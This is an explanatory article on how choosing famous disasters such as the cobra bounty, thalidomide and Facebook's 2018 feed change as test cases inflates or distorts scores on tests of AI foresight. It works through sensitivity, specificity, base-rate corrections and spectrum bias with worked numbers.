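# Selection bias in tests of AI foresight built from famous unintended consequences

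## What does a test of foresight on past decisions measure?

A foresight test on past decisions checks how well a forecaster, human or machine, can predict what a decision will lead to. A researcher picks decisions whose consequences are already on record, such as a new law or a drug approval, describes each one as it stood before the consequences appeared, and scores the forecast against the record. Past decisions are useful because a researcher can score the forecasts immediately, whereas a forecast about a decision made this year may take a decade to prove right or wrong.

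Researchers now give tests of this kind to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which learn from large collections of text. Anyone who hopes such a system could warn a government or company before it acts will naturally look for past decisions that went wrong. The ones that come to mind are famous, such as the cobra bounty of colonial India, the sedative thalidomide, and Facebook's 2018 change to how it ranks posts. People remember these decisions because they turned out badly. The meaning of a score on them depends on what the system had to do to get it and how the decisions were chosen for the test.

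### A sample item

In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, He (2026) tested four language models on 40 policies whose effects economists and other social scientists had already measured. One policy, introduced in Israel in 1998, fined parents who collected their children late from daycare. The model receives the policy's name, the country and the year. It then chooses "increase", "decrease" or "no significant change" to say what would have happened to late pickups without the policy. The expected answer is "decrease", because lateness rose after the fines were introduced. He takes this result from a study by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini and gives the usual explanation, that the fine turned a moral obligation into a purchase.

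This question is retrospective. To test foresight, the researcher would instead tell the system that it is 1998 and that daycare centres in Israel are about to fine late parents, then ask whether late pickups will become more common, less common or neither. The correct answer is now "more common". The description must stop at the date of the decision, so it can't mention, for example, that economists later wrote about the case.

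Even then, the question's wording gives away part of the answer. A system asked what will happen to late pickups doesn't have to think of late pickups itself. An open question, such as "What will the fines lead to?", is harder to answer. It is also harder to mark, because someone has to compare a paragraph of predictions with a record of what happened.

He also uses yes/no items, such as "did the minimum wage increase decrease employment?" For Britain's national minimum wage of 1999, the answer scored as correct is "no". A system that expects damage from every policy gets that item wrong, and without such items it would never lose a point for expecting damage.

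### Whether something will go wrong, and what

Detecting harm means saying whether a decision will have a serious side effect, and naming the harm is the separate task of saying what the side effect will be.

A forecaster can be good at detecting that a decision will go wrong but poor at working out how, or the reverse. Suppose a system flags the daycare fines as risky because penalties often backfire, but expects the problem to be parents taking their children out of daycare. It has detected that there is a problem but misidentified it. Another system might work out exactly how the fines would backfire once someone tells it that they did, but be unable to tell which of a hundred new fines will backfire. An official with fifty proposals to read needs detection first, because there isn't time to investigate every imaginable harm in all fifty.

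The case set is the collection of past decisions in a test, each with its recorded outcome. If every decision in the case set was harmful, a researcher can still use it to test naming, since each case has a harm that the system can name correctly or incorrectly. The researcher has to limit the length of the answer, though, or a system that lists thirty possible harms for every decision will often include the real one. Such a case set cannot test detection, because the correct answer is always "yes, harm" and a system can give it without looking at the decision.

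### Which consequences count

Much of the vocabulary comes from the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, who published an article on the "unanticipated consequences" of purposive action in 1936. He wanted to explain why deliberate action, especially when formally organised, so often has results that nobody foresaw. The causes he listed included ignorance, errors of analysis and a preoccupation with immediate interests. In his later work he used "unintended" and "unanticipated" interchangeably, as most social scientists have since, but the distinction is worth keeping.

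An unintended consequence is a result that the people deciding were not aiming at, and an unanticipated consequence is one they did not foresee. People cannot intend a result they did not foresee, but they can foresee one they do not intend. For example, a doctor may prescribe a drug that she expects to make the patient feel sick, not because she wants that but because she judges the cure worth it. China's one-child policy may be a larger example. Susan Greenhalgh, who studied the making of the policy, reported in 2008 that officials expected the resulting shortage of girls, went ahead, and kept the subject out of public debate, though writers often present the shortage as something the government failed to foresee.

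If critics publicly warned of a harm before the decision, a system can get credit on a foresight test by repeating their warning. That may be a useful skill, but it differs from seeing something that everybody at the time had missed. To tell the two skills apart, a researcher has to record who had predicted what in each case.

Unintended consequences also differ in direction. Some are unexpected benefits, as when aspirin, a painkiller, turned out to help prevent heart attacks. Others are drawbacks that accompany the intended result, as when irrigation brings farmers water but also waterborne disease. Perverse results work against the purpose of the decision. For example, irrigation meant to raise harvests can leave so much salt in the soil that harvests fall. The daycare fines are another example.

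Drawbacks and perverse results both count as serious side effects if the harm exceeds a severity threshold, whether or not anyone foresaw it. The researcher sets this threshold before drawing any cases, because otherwise it is too easy to move it later to suit a favourite example. The daycare fines are famous but would probably fall below most reasonable thresholds, since the harm was some extra waiting by the staff.

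### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose a researcher draws 200 decisions without regard to how they turned out or how much anyone has written about them. A system predicts "harm" or "no harm" for each, and the researcher compares the predictions with the record. The counts below are invented.

| | Serious side effect | No serious side effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System predicts harm | 15 | 45 | 60 |
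| System predicts no harm | 5 | 135 | 140 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful decisions for which the system predicts harm, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. Specificity is the share of harmless decisions for which it predicts no harm, here 135 out of 180, also 75%. Its predictions of harm for the other 45 harmless decisions are false alarms. Positive predictive value is the share of the system's harm predictions that are correct, here 15 out of 60, or 25%. Someone who acted on every warning from this system would therefore be acting on a false alarm three times out of four.

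Two further terms describe the decisions rather than the system. The harm share is the share of decisions in the case set that had a serious side effect, here 20 out of 200, or 10%. The base rate is the same share among all decisions of that kind. Because the researcher drew these 200 without looking at outcomes, their harm share is a fair estimate of the base rate. In a set of famous disasters, the harm share is 100% whatever the base rate is.

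Suppose the researcher now keeps only the 20 harmful decisions and also tests a one-line program that prints "harm" for every input. The program gets all 20 right and the system in the table gets 15, even though the system has at least some ability to tell harmful decisions from harmless ones and the program has none. A superb forecaster would also get all 20 right, so this score can't distinguish it from the program. If the researcher puts the 180 harmless decisions back, the program is right on only 20 of the 200, with 180 false alarms and a specificity of zero, while the system is right on 150.

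Overall accuracy on the full 200 can also mislead. A program that always prints "no harm" is right 180 times, compared with the system's 150, but catches none of the harmful decisions. Reporting both sensitivity and specificity exposes both programs, and measuring specificity requires harmless cases.

Social scientists recognize the same gap in their own work. *Thinking Clearly with Data*, a textbook on quantitative reasoning (Bueno de Mesquita and Fowler, 2021), illustrates the rule that "correlation requires variation" with an imagined town of 10,000 where 500 people fall ill. Health officials find that all 500 drank tap water the day before they went to hospital. The other 9,500 people drank it too, so there is no association between drinking it and falling ill. Officials who looked only at the sick could mistake the water for the cause.

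They also give a real example in which the missing column would have made a forecast wrong. By 1986 there had been 33 suicide attacks in the decade, nearly all of them by Hezbollah, a Shi'a militia in Lebanon. Someone who looked only at the attacks could have concluded that Islam was the main predictor and watched Muslim countries for the next one, although almost no Muslim-majority country had seen one. In 1987 the Tamil Tigers, secular separatists in Sri Lanka, carried out their first suicide attack.

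### Selection on the outcome

Choosing cases because of how they turned out is called selection on the outcome. Political scientists usually call it "selection on the dependent variable", where the dependent variable is what a study tries to explain. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) used wider sets of countries to test conclusions that other scholars had drawn from cases selected this way.

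Her simplest example concerns economic growth. Scholars who wanted to know why some developing countries had grown so fast tended to study Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments tightly controlled workers and unions during the years of fastest growth, and many of these scholars concluded that repressing labour helped an economy to grow. They gave reasons, for instance that foreign investors prefer a quiet workforce, but they had not checked whether slow-growing countries repressed labour just as much.

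Geddes checked whether the link between labor repression and growth held across Taiwan and all the developing countries for which the World Bank collected data. She left out rich oil exporters, communist states, countries with fewer than a million people and those that had spent more than a third of the period in civil war. She scored each country from 1 (free unions and legal, reasonably frequent strikes, as in India) to 4 (unions illegal or under complete control, or severe violence against workers, as in Syria), and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. The link disappeared in this sample. Differences in repression accounted for about 7% of the variation in growth, and the more repressive countries grew, if anything, a little more slowly. Geddes notes that a comparison of two variables cannot refute the theory, since a relationship might reappear after controls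 for other differences between countries. But the evidence that had persuaded people did not support the theory.

Another of her retests comes closer to a test of prediction. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had argued from the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions that pressure from abroad, above all defeat in war or the threat of invasion, helps to set off revolutions where the social structure is ripe for them. Geddes looked at Latin American countries which in her judgement had that structure, among them Mexico, Peru, Bolivia and Paraguay, and checked whether a revolution followed within twenty years of a defeat that involved invasion or loss of territory. She found eight such defeats. One fits the theory, since Bolivia lost a war in 1935 and had a revolution in 1952. No revolution followed the other seven within twenty years, and two revolutions, in Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979,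 came without any recent defeat.

Treated as a forecasting rule, "defeat brings revolution" was therefore right in one of its eight predictions, a positive predictive value of 12.5%. It predicted one of the three revolutions and missed the other two. These numbers are very small, and Geddes grants that she did not choose the countries at random and that defeat in war is a crude measure of the pressure Skocpol had in mind. A looser measure might capture the two missed revolutions, but Geddes argues that it would also add dozens of country-years in which a threat did not lead to revolution. A study of only the three successful revolutions could not have found the seven false alarms.

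Selection on the outcome can also happen unintentionally. Specialists on East Asia had picked their countries by region, not by growth, and among those countries repression and growth did rise together. But East Asian economies grew by 5.2% a year on average between 1960 and 1982, against 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so choosing the region amounted to choosing fast growers. Choosing famous decisions can have the same effect. A famous case here is a decision that people have written about widely because its outcome was surprising. A researcher who takes decisions from textbooks and newspaper retrospectives may not select them by outcome, but other writers already have, since they were unlikely to cover a decision that worked as intended.

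## How did the cobra bounty, thalidomide and Facebook's 2018 ranking change become standard examples?

Writers tend to tell all three stories as cases of somebody meaning well and making things worse, but the evidence behind them is very uneven. Nobody disputes the harm thalidomide did. Researchers still disagree about how much harm Facebook's change caused, and the events in the cobra story may never have happened. Whoever writes the answer key for a test has to decide what the correct prediction was, which is hard for the Facebook and cobra cases.

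### The cobra bounty

In the usual telling, the British in colonial Delhi offered a reward for dead cobras, and residents began breeding cobras to collect it. Officials found out and stopped paying, so the breeders released their snakes, which left Delhi with more cobras than before. The German economist Horst Siebert named the effect in *Der Kobra-Effekt* (2001), a book on mistakes in economic policy. Others have repeated the story without checking it. In 2012 a finance professor told it on the American podcast Freakonomics, attributing the scheme to "the British governor, or whoever" and giving no source. A later newsletter, Consequences' *Delhi's British government paid for dead cobras to cut…*, describes families keeping breeding pairs in pits and feeding the young until they were big enough to hand in. Le Breton (2024), in *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze*, found little evidence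 for the Delhi story.

The British did pay for dead snakes elsewhere in India. The most detailed reconstruction is *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, for which the Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake-rescue group, searched newspapers and colonial files. In 1872 the Madras Presidency, a large province in the south, began paying two annas (an eighth of a rupee) for every venomous snake. People brought in 74 snakes in March 1872 and 425,057 in March 1873. Over the full year the government paid £15,728 for more than 1.25 million snakes. In May 1873 it restricted the reward to cobras and halved it to one anna.

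The breeding claim appeared in a London newspaper that September. The writer thought the cost had alarmed the Madras government. He mentioned an allegation that some people bred cobras for the money, but added that the province had so much scrubland that people could catch a seemingly unlimited number of snakes.

Four years later, officials in Bombay used the claim to decide policy. In a resolution of April 1877, they considered whether higher rewards would reduce deaths from snakebite, and decided against raising them because there could be "little doubt" that this would "put a premium on breeding" snakes. The Friends of Snakes Society points out that the officials cited no breeder and no investigation, so their claim was a forecast.

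Edward Nicholson, an army doctor, made a similar forecast after running his own reward scheme. According to the British Library's *Destruction of Venomous Snakes in India* (2012), he began in Bangalore in 1873 by paying eight annas a cobra, and villagers brought him as many as 20 at a time. He cut the rate to three annas and the supply fell. He warned that if the reward were high enough, people would fetch cobras from far away and keep them alive until they could sell them, so the government would spend without limit and Bangalore would have nearly as many cobras as ever. In his 1874 book *Indian Snakes*, Nicholson explained that he had cut the rate because of the expense. The book's chapter on extermination schemes doesn't mention breeding, but it does describe a different failure that he had been able to check. Only about 5% of the snakes that Bangalore's municipality paid for in 1871 were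 venomous.

By 1887 the rumour was persistent enough that the Bombay government asked the Bombay Natural History Society whether people in the Satara and Ratnagiri districts were breeding snakes for the reward. H. M. Phipson, the society's honorary secretary, answered in *Snake-Breeding for the Government Reward* that this was "highly improbable". As far as he knew, cobras had never bred in captivity, and he doubted that anyone could breed the two local vipers without a carefully built snake house. He suspected that the rumour came from forest people who collected snake eggs and kept them until they hatched, in case the young were venomous and earned a reward. Some people might also have kept pregnant vipers briefly and claimed the reward for their young. He saw little harm in either practice.

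Phipson's reply was a letter giving his opinion, with the agreement of one colleague, and it described no enquiry in the districts. The Friends of Snakes Society presents it as the result of an expert investigation. Its modern account also leaves out the comment the journal printed below the letter, which said that district officers often referred to such rumours and that "the sooner the truth is ascertained the better".

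Its other main witness is Sir Joseph Fayrer, who headed the medical board of the India Office in London. In a note of November 1891, Fayrer wrote that breeding venomous snakes "would never pay" because they take so long to grow. At a meeting in about 1892, another doctor, Surgeon-General Beatson, said that rewards led people to keep and breed snakes. Fayrer replied, "That would not pay," and Beatson answered that he had heard of it being done.

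The Friends of Snakes Society finds Fayrer especially credible because he advocated rewards. It would be too strong to say that this makes him less credible, but it gave him a motive to dismiss the main objection to rewards, which was that people would breed snakes to claim them. His argument about cost is more persuasive than his authority. Government figures that Fayrer reproduced show that Bombay paid 7,848 rupees for 433,795 snakes destroyed in 1889, or less than a third of an anna each. A day's ordinary work in Bengal paid about two annas in 1874, so a breeder earning the average Bombay rate would have needed about seven snakes to match it. However, Fayrer assumed that breeders would have to raise their snakes to full size, while Phipson's letter describes people claiming rewards for newborn ones.

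Hansard (1907), the record of the British parliament, shows that an MP named Rees asked the government to save the money it spent on rewards. He treated breeding by snake charmers as an established fact. The minister replied that the rewards usually cost less than £200 a year for all of India, but he didn't comment on the breeding.

The surviving evidence is a series of allegations, predictions and denials. The Friends of Snakes Society found no contemporary documentation of a breeding operation and no record of a prosecution. This does not prove that nobody in India raised cobras for money, since anyone who did would have kept quiet about it. The end of the Delhi story has even less support. Nobody has produced a record of breeders releasing their snakes or of cobras becoming more numerous as a result. Madras reduced its reward but did not abolish it.

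In 1877, Bombay officials predicted that people would breed snakes to collect a bounty. A modern test based on the Delhi story would mark that prediction correct, even though the breeding may never have happened. Hanoi is a better candidate for a researcher who wants a bounty that people did exploit in this way. The French colonial government there paid for rat tails in 1902. The historian Michael Vann, who found daily counts of killed rats in the French archives, told Freakonomics that a health official discovered a rat farm just outside the city.

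### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as an over-the-counter sedative in October 1957. Other companies sold it in dozens of countries, including Britain from 1958. Its makers advertised it as exceptionally safe, partly because even large overdoses were rarely fatal, and many women took it for morning sickness.

Thalidomide can damage an embryo during a period of about two weeks in early pregnancy. Women who took it during that time gave birth to children with shortened or missing limbs, and often with damage to the ears, eyes or internal organs. In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, told Grünenthal that he suspected the drug. The company withdrew it in West Germany later that month, after a newspaper reported his suspicion, and the British distributor followed within days. Canada did not withdraw it until March 1962. The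 usual estimate is that the drug harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, many of whom died in infancy. The exact number is unknown, partly because nobody counted the miscarriages it also caused.

Thalidomide never went on general sale in the United States. Frances Kelsey had just joined the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell the drug in September 1960. She judged the company's evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more. In early 1961 she read a doctor's letter in the *British Medical Journal* linking long use of the drug to nerve damage. By May she was asking Merrell for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. The company withdrew its application in March 1962. By then it had given tablets to more than a thousand American doctors for what it called clinical trials, and the FDA later counted 17 births in the country affected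 by the drug.

Kelsey comes closer than anyone in these three stories to a successful forecaster, but she did not predict missing limbs. She saw that the company couldn't show the drug was safe, noticed a harm it had failed to report, and then asked about pregnancy. In a foresight test, this would count as good detection, long before anyone could have named the harm. If the only accepted answer were "birth defects", she would get little credit for the first months of her refusal.

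Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide in the United States helped make the case famous. In July 1962 the *Washington Post* put her story on its front page, and in October Congress passed a law that required drug companies to prove that their products were effective as well as safe. In Europe, photographs of the children and long campaigns for compensation kept the story in the news for years.

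Thalidomide returned as a licensed medicine. In the 1960s Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Jerusalem, gave it as a sedative to patients with a painful complication of leprosy and found that their skin healed. The FDA approved it for that complication in 1998 and for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, in 2006, with strict rules to prevent patients from taking it while pregnant. These approvals, the sale in 1957 and Kelsey's refusal were separate decisions with very different results. A forecaster given only the word "thalidomide" can't tell which decision to judge.

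### Facebook's ranking change

On 11 January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would change how it orders posts in users' feeds. Posts that started conversations between friends and relatives would appear higher, and posts from businesses and news publishers lower. He called the goal "meaningful social interactions" and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

Facebook's software estimates how likely a user is to respond to each post in various ways, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results. Posts with high totals appear near the top of the user's feed. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz, *Wall Street Journal*, 2021) reported the weights used in the 2018 change, based on leaked company documents. A like counted for one point, an emoji reaction for five, and a substantial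 comment for as many as 30. A post that started a furious argument could therefore rank above one that many people enjoyed but few commented on.

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied the documents. In them, the company's researchers warned that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. European political parties had told Facebook that they now posted more negative material because it reached more people. Staff at one Polish party estimated that negative posts had risen from half of their output to 80%. Without the leak, few people outside the company would have known this. Haugen's testimony to the US Senate in October 2021 made the ranking change a standard example of a metric that backfired.

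The internal findings show that staff saw a problem and had a plausible explanation for it, but not how much of the problem the 2018 change caused, since angry posts had done well on Facebook before. No outside researcher has compared users who got the new ranking with similar users who kept the old one. The published field experiments compare other feeds and support some parts of the familiar story better than others.

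The largest experiments took place around the American election of 2020, with the cooperation of Meta, Facebook's parent company. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues randomly assigned about 23,000 consenting Facebook users to either the normal ranking or a time-ordered feed for three months. As the story implies, users with the time-ordered feed spent much less time on Facebook and saw less uncivil language. But they also saw about two thirds more content from untrustworthy sources, which does not fit the story. Political polarization did not differ significantly between the groups.

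The same team tested reshares separately in *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News but Do Not Detectably Affect Beliefs or Opinions* (2023). Removing all reshared posts for three months reduced how much political news people saw, including news from untrustworthy sources. This supports the internal warnings about reshares. The change again had no significant effect on polarization, and users without reshares knew less about the news.

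Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, but Do They?*, objected that Facebook had emergency measures against misinformation in place around the election. The normal feed in the comparison therefore contained less misinformation than usual, so the experiment may have made the ranking look better than it was.

Experiments on X, formerly Twitter, found clearer effects of ranking. Milli and colleagues, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), compared the posts X's ranking selected with those the same users would have seen in chronological order. Among political posts, 62% of those the ranking selected expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. Piccardi and colleagues, in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*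 (2025), used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. This changed how warmly people felt towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues assigned users to a ranked or a time-ordered feed for seven weeks. Switching to the ranked feed made some of users' political opinions more conservative, but switching off it had no comparable effect. Neither change significantly affected hostility between supporters of the two parties.

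Together, these experiments make it likely that ranking by engagement shows people more angry content, but the evidence that it makes them more polarized is mixed. The experiments change the feeds of some users while publishers and politicians go on posting as before, so they can't measure what happens when a new ranking gives every party in a country a reason to become nastier, which is the harm the Polish party described. An answer key for this case can therefore defensibly include "more angry posts", but "a more polarized society" goes beyond the evidence.

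### From a decision to a case set

A decision has to pass through several filters before it becomes a test item. It has to cause harm, and someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to the decision, and publish an account. Other writers then have to retell the story, and a researcher has to choose it for the test.

These filters favour harms that are easy to notice and become public. Doctors detected thalidomide's effects within a few years because the limb defects it caused were otherwise very rare. A drug that slightly raised the number of heart attacks could have harmed more people without anyone noticing. Facebook's staff detected a problem early, but outsiders could tell the story only after a leak.

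People can blame the wrong cause even when the harm is clear. In 2007 the US Army base at Fort Benning offered hunters $40 for each wild pig's tail, and the pig population grew. A Freakonomics producer attributed the growth to the end of a drought and to the cafeteria leftovers that the base gave hunters as bait. A local meat processor told the programme that people had asked him for spare tails, but this kind of fraud could not have increased the number of wild pigs.

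Stories with a good plot are more likely to be retold. Mexico City's limits on driving, which led many people to buy a second and often older car, are better documented than the cobra bounty but make a less vivid story. The cobra story also shows that a harm can pass the later filters without passing the earlier ones, since people told and retold it although no one had detected a breeder.

Harmless decisions can get through the filters too, but less often. Someone may study a decision, find that nothing went wrong and publish the result. The table starts with 100,000 decisions, 5% of which cause serious harm. All the numbers are invented, including the 5%.

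| Filter | Harmful: share passing | Harmful: number left | Harmless: share passing | Harmless: number left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm occurs, or does not | | 5,000 | | 95,000 |
| Someone finds out what happened | 50% | 2,500 | 20% | 19,000 |
| Someone attributes it to the decision | 50% | 1,250 | 50% | 9,500 |
| Someone tells the story | 40% | 500 | 5% | 475 |
| Others retell it | 20% | 100 | 2% | 9.5 |
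| A researcher picks it | 50% | 50 | 10% | 0.95 |

The researcher ends up with about 51 cases, of which 50 (98%) are harmful, against a base rate of 5%. Even the most lopsided filter, retelling, passes harmful decisions at only ten times the rate of harmless ones, but the pass rates multiply across the filters. A harmful decision has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching the case set (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5), and a harmless one has a 1 in 100,000 chance (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1).

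The general rule uses odds, meaning the number of harmful decisions divided by the number of harmless ones:

odds in the case set = odds among all decisions × (harmful pass rate ÷ harmless pass rate)

Here the original odds of harm are 5 to 95 and the ratio of pass rates is 1,000, so the odds in the case set are about 53 to 1. With the same filters, a base rate of 1% would give a harm share of 91%, and a base rate of 20% would give 99.6%. Someone who saw only the case set could hardly tell whether one decision in a hundred goes badly wrong in the field or one in five.

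A researcher who knows about this problem can't fix it when she chooses her cases from the retold stories. Suppose she gives every story the same chance of selection, however it ended. The ratio of pass rates falls from 1,000 to 200, but the expected share of harmful cases is still 91%, because 100 of the 109.5 stories available to her are about harm.

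## How much does choosing cases by outcome change the score?

In the last example, the invented filters raised the share of harmful decisions from 5% to 98%. The effect on a system's score depends on which mistakes the system makes. A test made up mostly of disasters raises the score of a system that predicts harm too readily, and lowers the score of one that recognises harmless decisions better than harmful ones. Simple arithmetic gives the size of the change if the decisions in the test resemble those the system will meet in use, but studies of medical tests give reason to doubt that they will.

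### Two systems and two harm shares

Let s be a system's sensitivity, c its specificity and q the harm share of the case set. Harmful decisions make up a share q of the set and the system gets a share s of them right, so they add qs to its accuracy. Harmless decisions add (1 − q)c. Together:

accuracy on the case set = qs + (1 − q)c

For accuracy in use, where the system meets decisions as they come, the base rate p replaces q. The positive predictive value in use is the share of all decisions that are harmful and flagged, divided by the share that are flagged for any reason:

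positive predictive value = ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − c))

In an invented example, System A predicts harm readily, so it misses few harmful decisions but raises many false alarms. System B warns less often. The 5% base rate is an assumption, since real base rates vary by field.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (s) | 95% | 75% |
| Specificity (c) | 40% | 90% |
| Accuracy at a harm share of 90% | 89.5% | 76.5% |
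| Accuracy at a base rate of 5% | 42.8% | 89.3% |
| Positive predictive value at a harm share of 90% | 93% | 99% |
| Positive predictive value at a base rate of 5% | 8% | 28% |

A scores 13 percentage points higher than B on the case set but more than 46 points lower in use, although neither system has changed. Among 2,000 ordinary decisions, 100 would have a serious side effect. A would flag 95 of these and 1,140 of the 1,900 harmless decisions, while B would flag 75 of them and 190 of the harmless ones.

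Subtracting accuracy in use from accuracy on the case set gives the exact effect of the selection:

change in accuracy = (q − p)(s − c)

A's accuracy rises by 0.85 × 0.55, or almost 47 points, while B's falls by 0.85 × 0.15, or almost 13 points. A system with equal sensitivity and specificity would have the same accuracy on any case set. A and B tie at a harm share of about 71%, with A ranking first above that share and B below it.

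B's higher accuracy in use does not show that it is the better system. The program that always prints "no harm" would be more accurate than both, at 95%. A catches 20 more of the 100 harmful decisions than B but raises 950 more false alarms. Which system is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

### A case set with no harmless decisions

If every decision in the case set was harmful, then q = 1 and the formula multiplies specificity by zero, so accuracy on the set equals s, which is 95% for A and 75% for B.

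Specificity could therefore be anything from 0 to 1, and accuracy in use anything from ps to ps + (1 − p). If a system scores 95% on a set of disasters and the base rate is 5%, its accuracy could be anything from 4.8% to 99.8%, and its positive predictive value anything from 4.8% to 100%. The low figures apply if it predicts harm for every harmless decision, and the high figures if it never raises a false alarm. The range of possible accuracy is always 1 − p wide, so the rarer serious side effects are, the less a score on disasters narrows it down. Adding more disasters doesn't help, because even ten thousand of them would measure s very precisely but leave c unknown.

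A handful of harmless cases helps only a little. Suppose a case set of 50 decisions has a harm share of 90%, and A gets two of the five harmless decisions right. The 95% confidence interval for A's specificity then runs from about 5% to 85%. Even if the researcher knew A's sensitivity exactly, A's accuracy in use could be anywhere from about 10% to 86%. If there were 50 harmless decisions and A got 20 right, the interval for specificity would narrow to 26% to 55%, and the range for accuracy in use would narrow to 30% to 57%.

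### Correcting a probability for a different base rate

A study can choose cases by outcome and still be sound. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) recommends doing so when the event of interest is rare. Its example is a record of pairs of countries in each year since the Second World War, in which the two countries were at war in only 1,042 of 303,814 entries (0.34%). A researcher adding new information to such a record can keep all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, which saves about 99% of the variable cost of collecting data. King and Zeng thought it was seldom worth collecting more than about two to five times as many peaceful pairs as wars.

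A statistical model fitted to such a sample will overestimate the chance of war, because the sample has too many wars in it. King and Zeng give a correction that a researcher can apply if the true share of wars is known. Like the rule for the filters, it is easiest to follow in odds:

corrected odds = predicted odds × (odds of harm in use ÷ odds of harm in the case set)

If a system is calibrated on a case set with a harm share of 50%, its probabilities match the frequencies in that set, so 70% of the decisions to which it gives a 0.70 probability of harm did turn out to be harmful. The predicted odds for one of these decisions are 0.70 ÷ 0.30, or 2.33. The odds of harm are 1 in the case set but 5 ÷ 95, or 0.053, in use, where the harm share is 5%. Multiplying the predicted odds by 0.053 gives corrected odds of 0.123, which lowers the probability of harm from 0.70 to 0.11.

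The correction is larger when the case set consists mostly of disasters. If a system is calibrated on a set in which 90% of cases ended in harm, its prediction of 0.95 corresponds to a probability of 0.10 at a base rate of 5%. If every case ended in harm, the odds of harm in the set are infinite and the correction can't be calculated. King and Zeng's proof requires that the sample include both outcomes.

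The corrected probability also depends heavily on the base rate. The same 0.70 becomes 0.02 if the base rate is 1% and 0.37 if it is 20%. The correction does not change the order of the predictions.

The correction takes an extra step for language models. King and Zeng corrected models that a researcher had fitted to the sample, so those models' probabilities reflected the sample's share of harmful cases. Most language models have not been fitted to the case set, so their probabilities reflect a rate of harm learned in training, which nobody has measured. The researcher first has to check how often harm followed the model's 70% predictions in the case set. If harm followed 85% of them, the number to correct is 0.85.

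### What the correction assumes

A calibrated prediction combines the rate of harm among the decisions in the set with how many times as common a description like this one is among harmful decisions as among harmless ones. In the example, that ratio is 2.33. The correction replaces the rate of harm but keeps the ratio, so it assumes that the ratio is still 2.33 when the AI is in use.

That will be true if the harmful decisions in the test resemble those in use, and the harmless decisions in the test resemble the harmless ones in use. The accuracy formula relies on the same assumption, because replacing q with p leaves s and c unchanged.

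King and Zeng warn that researchers can easily break this assumption without noticing. In their example, a researcher compares all the liver cancer patients in a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who do not have the disease. The groups differ in more than the disease, because the patients also sought medical care, found the right specialist and had the right tests. One remedy is to draw the comparison group from people who had the same liver cancer test and turned out not to have the disease, although the results then apply only to people with similar symptoms who seek care.

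A researcher who mixes famous disasters with randomly drawn regulations makes the same mistake. The disasters will tend to involve large countries, big companies and decisions that many people have written about, while a typical regulation might change how paint is labelled. A system could separate the two groups almost perfectly by picking out the decisions that sound important, but that would not help an official with fifty proposals of similar importance.

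### Spectrum bias

Spectrum bias is the distortion that arises when the harmful or harmless cases in a test are easier or more extreme than those met in use. The term comes from medicine, where "spectrum" refers to the range of patients in a study. *Critical Appraisal of Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, a textbook chapter from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that studies which recruit sick and healthy people separately often include patients with more clear-cut conditions than those seen in a clinic.

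Clear-cut cases are easier because most diseases come in degrees and all tests make errors. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The Spectrum Effect in Tests for Risk Prediction, Screening, and Diagnosis*, explain that a small measurement error matters most for people near the cut-off between healthy and ill. A slightly wrong blood sugar reading may change the diagnosis of someone on the borderline of diabetes, but not of someone with a severe case. A study with few borderline patients therefore makes the test look more accurate than it is. Their hypothetical example is a pregnancy test that researchers try out only at an antenatal clinic, where nearly everyone is either clearly pregnant or a companion who is clearly not, and few women are in the first days of pregnancy.

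They also give a hypothetical example of a family doctor considering a new test for bacterial infection. One study compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from an orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. About 10% of the doctor's own patients with symptoms of a bacterial infection have one, so he calculates that a positive result will be correct 78% of the time. A second study tried the test on the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which means a positive result is correct only 50% of the time. The doctor's estimate was far too high even though he had adjusted the first study's results for the base rate.

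The same could happen to system B. Suppose its sensitivity of 75% and specificity of 90% were measured on notorious disasters and obviously safe decisions, and fall to 50% and 80% on ordinary decisions. At a base rate of 5%, its accuracy in use would be 78.5% instead of 89.3%, and 12% of its warnings would be correct instead of 28%. Testers could not have predicted this drop from the scores on the case set.

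### Evidence from medical tests

The idea goes back to two American physicians, Ransohoff and Feinstein, who argued in 1978 that a study could overstate how well a test detects a disease and rules it out unless the study included a broad enough range of people with and without the disease. One of their two examples was carcinoembryonic antigen, a substance in the blood that researchers had hoped would reveal bowel cancer. An early study found it in 35 of 36 patients with cancer of the colon or rectum. The test later proved disappointing because many early tumours do not raise antigen levels, while smoking and liver disease can. Ransohoff and Feinstein thought that a better choice of patients might have prevented the early optimism, but two examples cannot show how large the distortion usually is.

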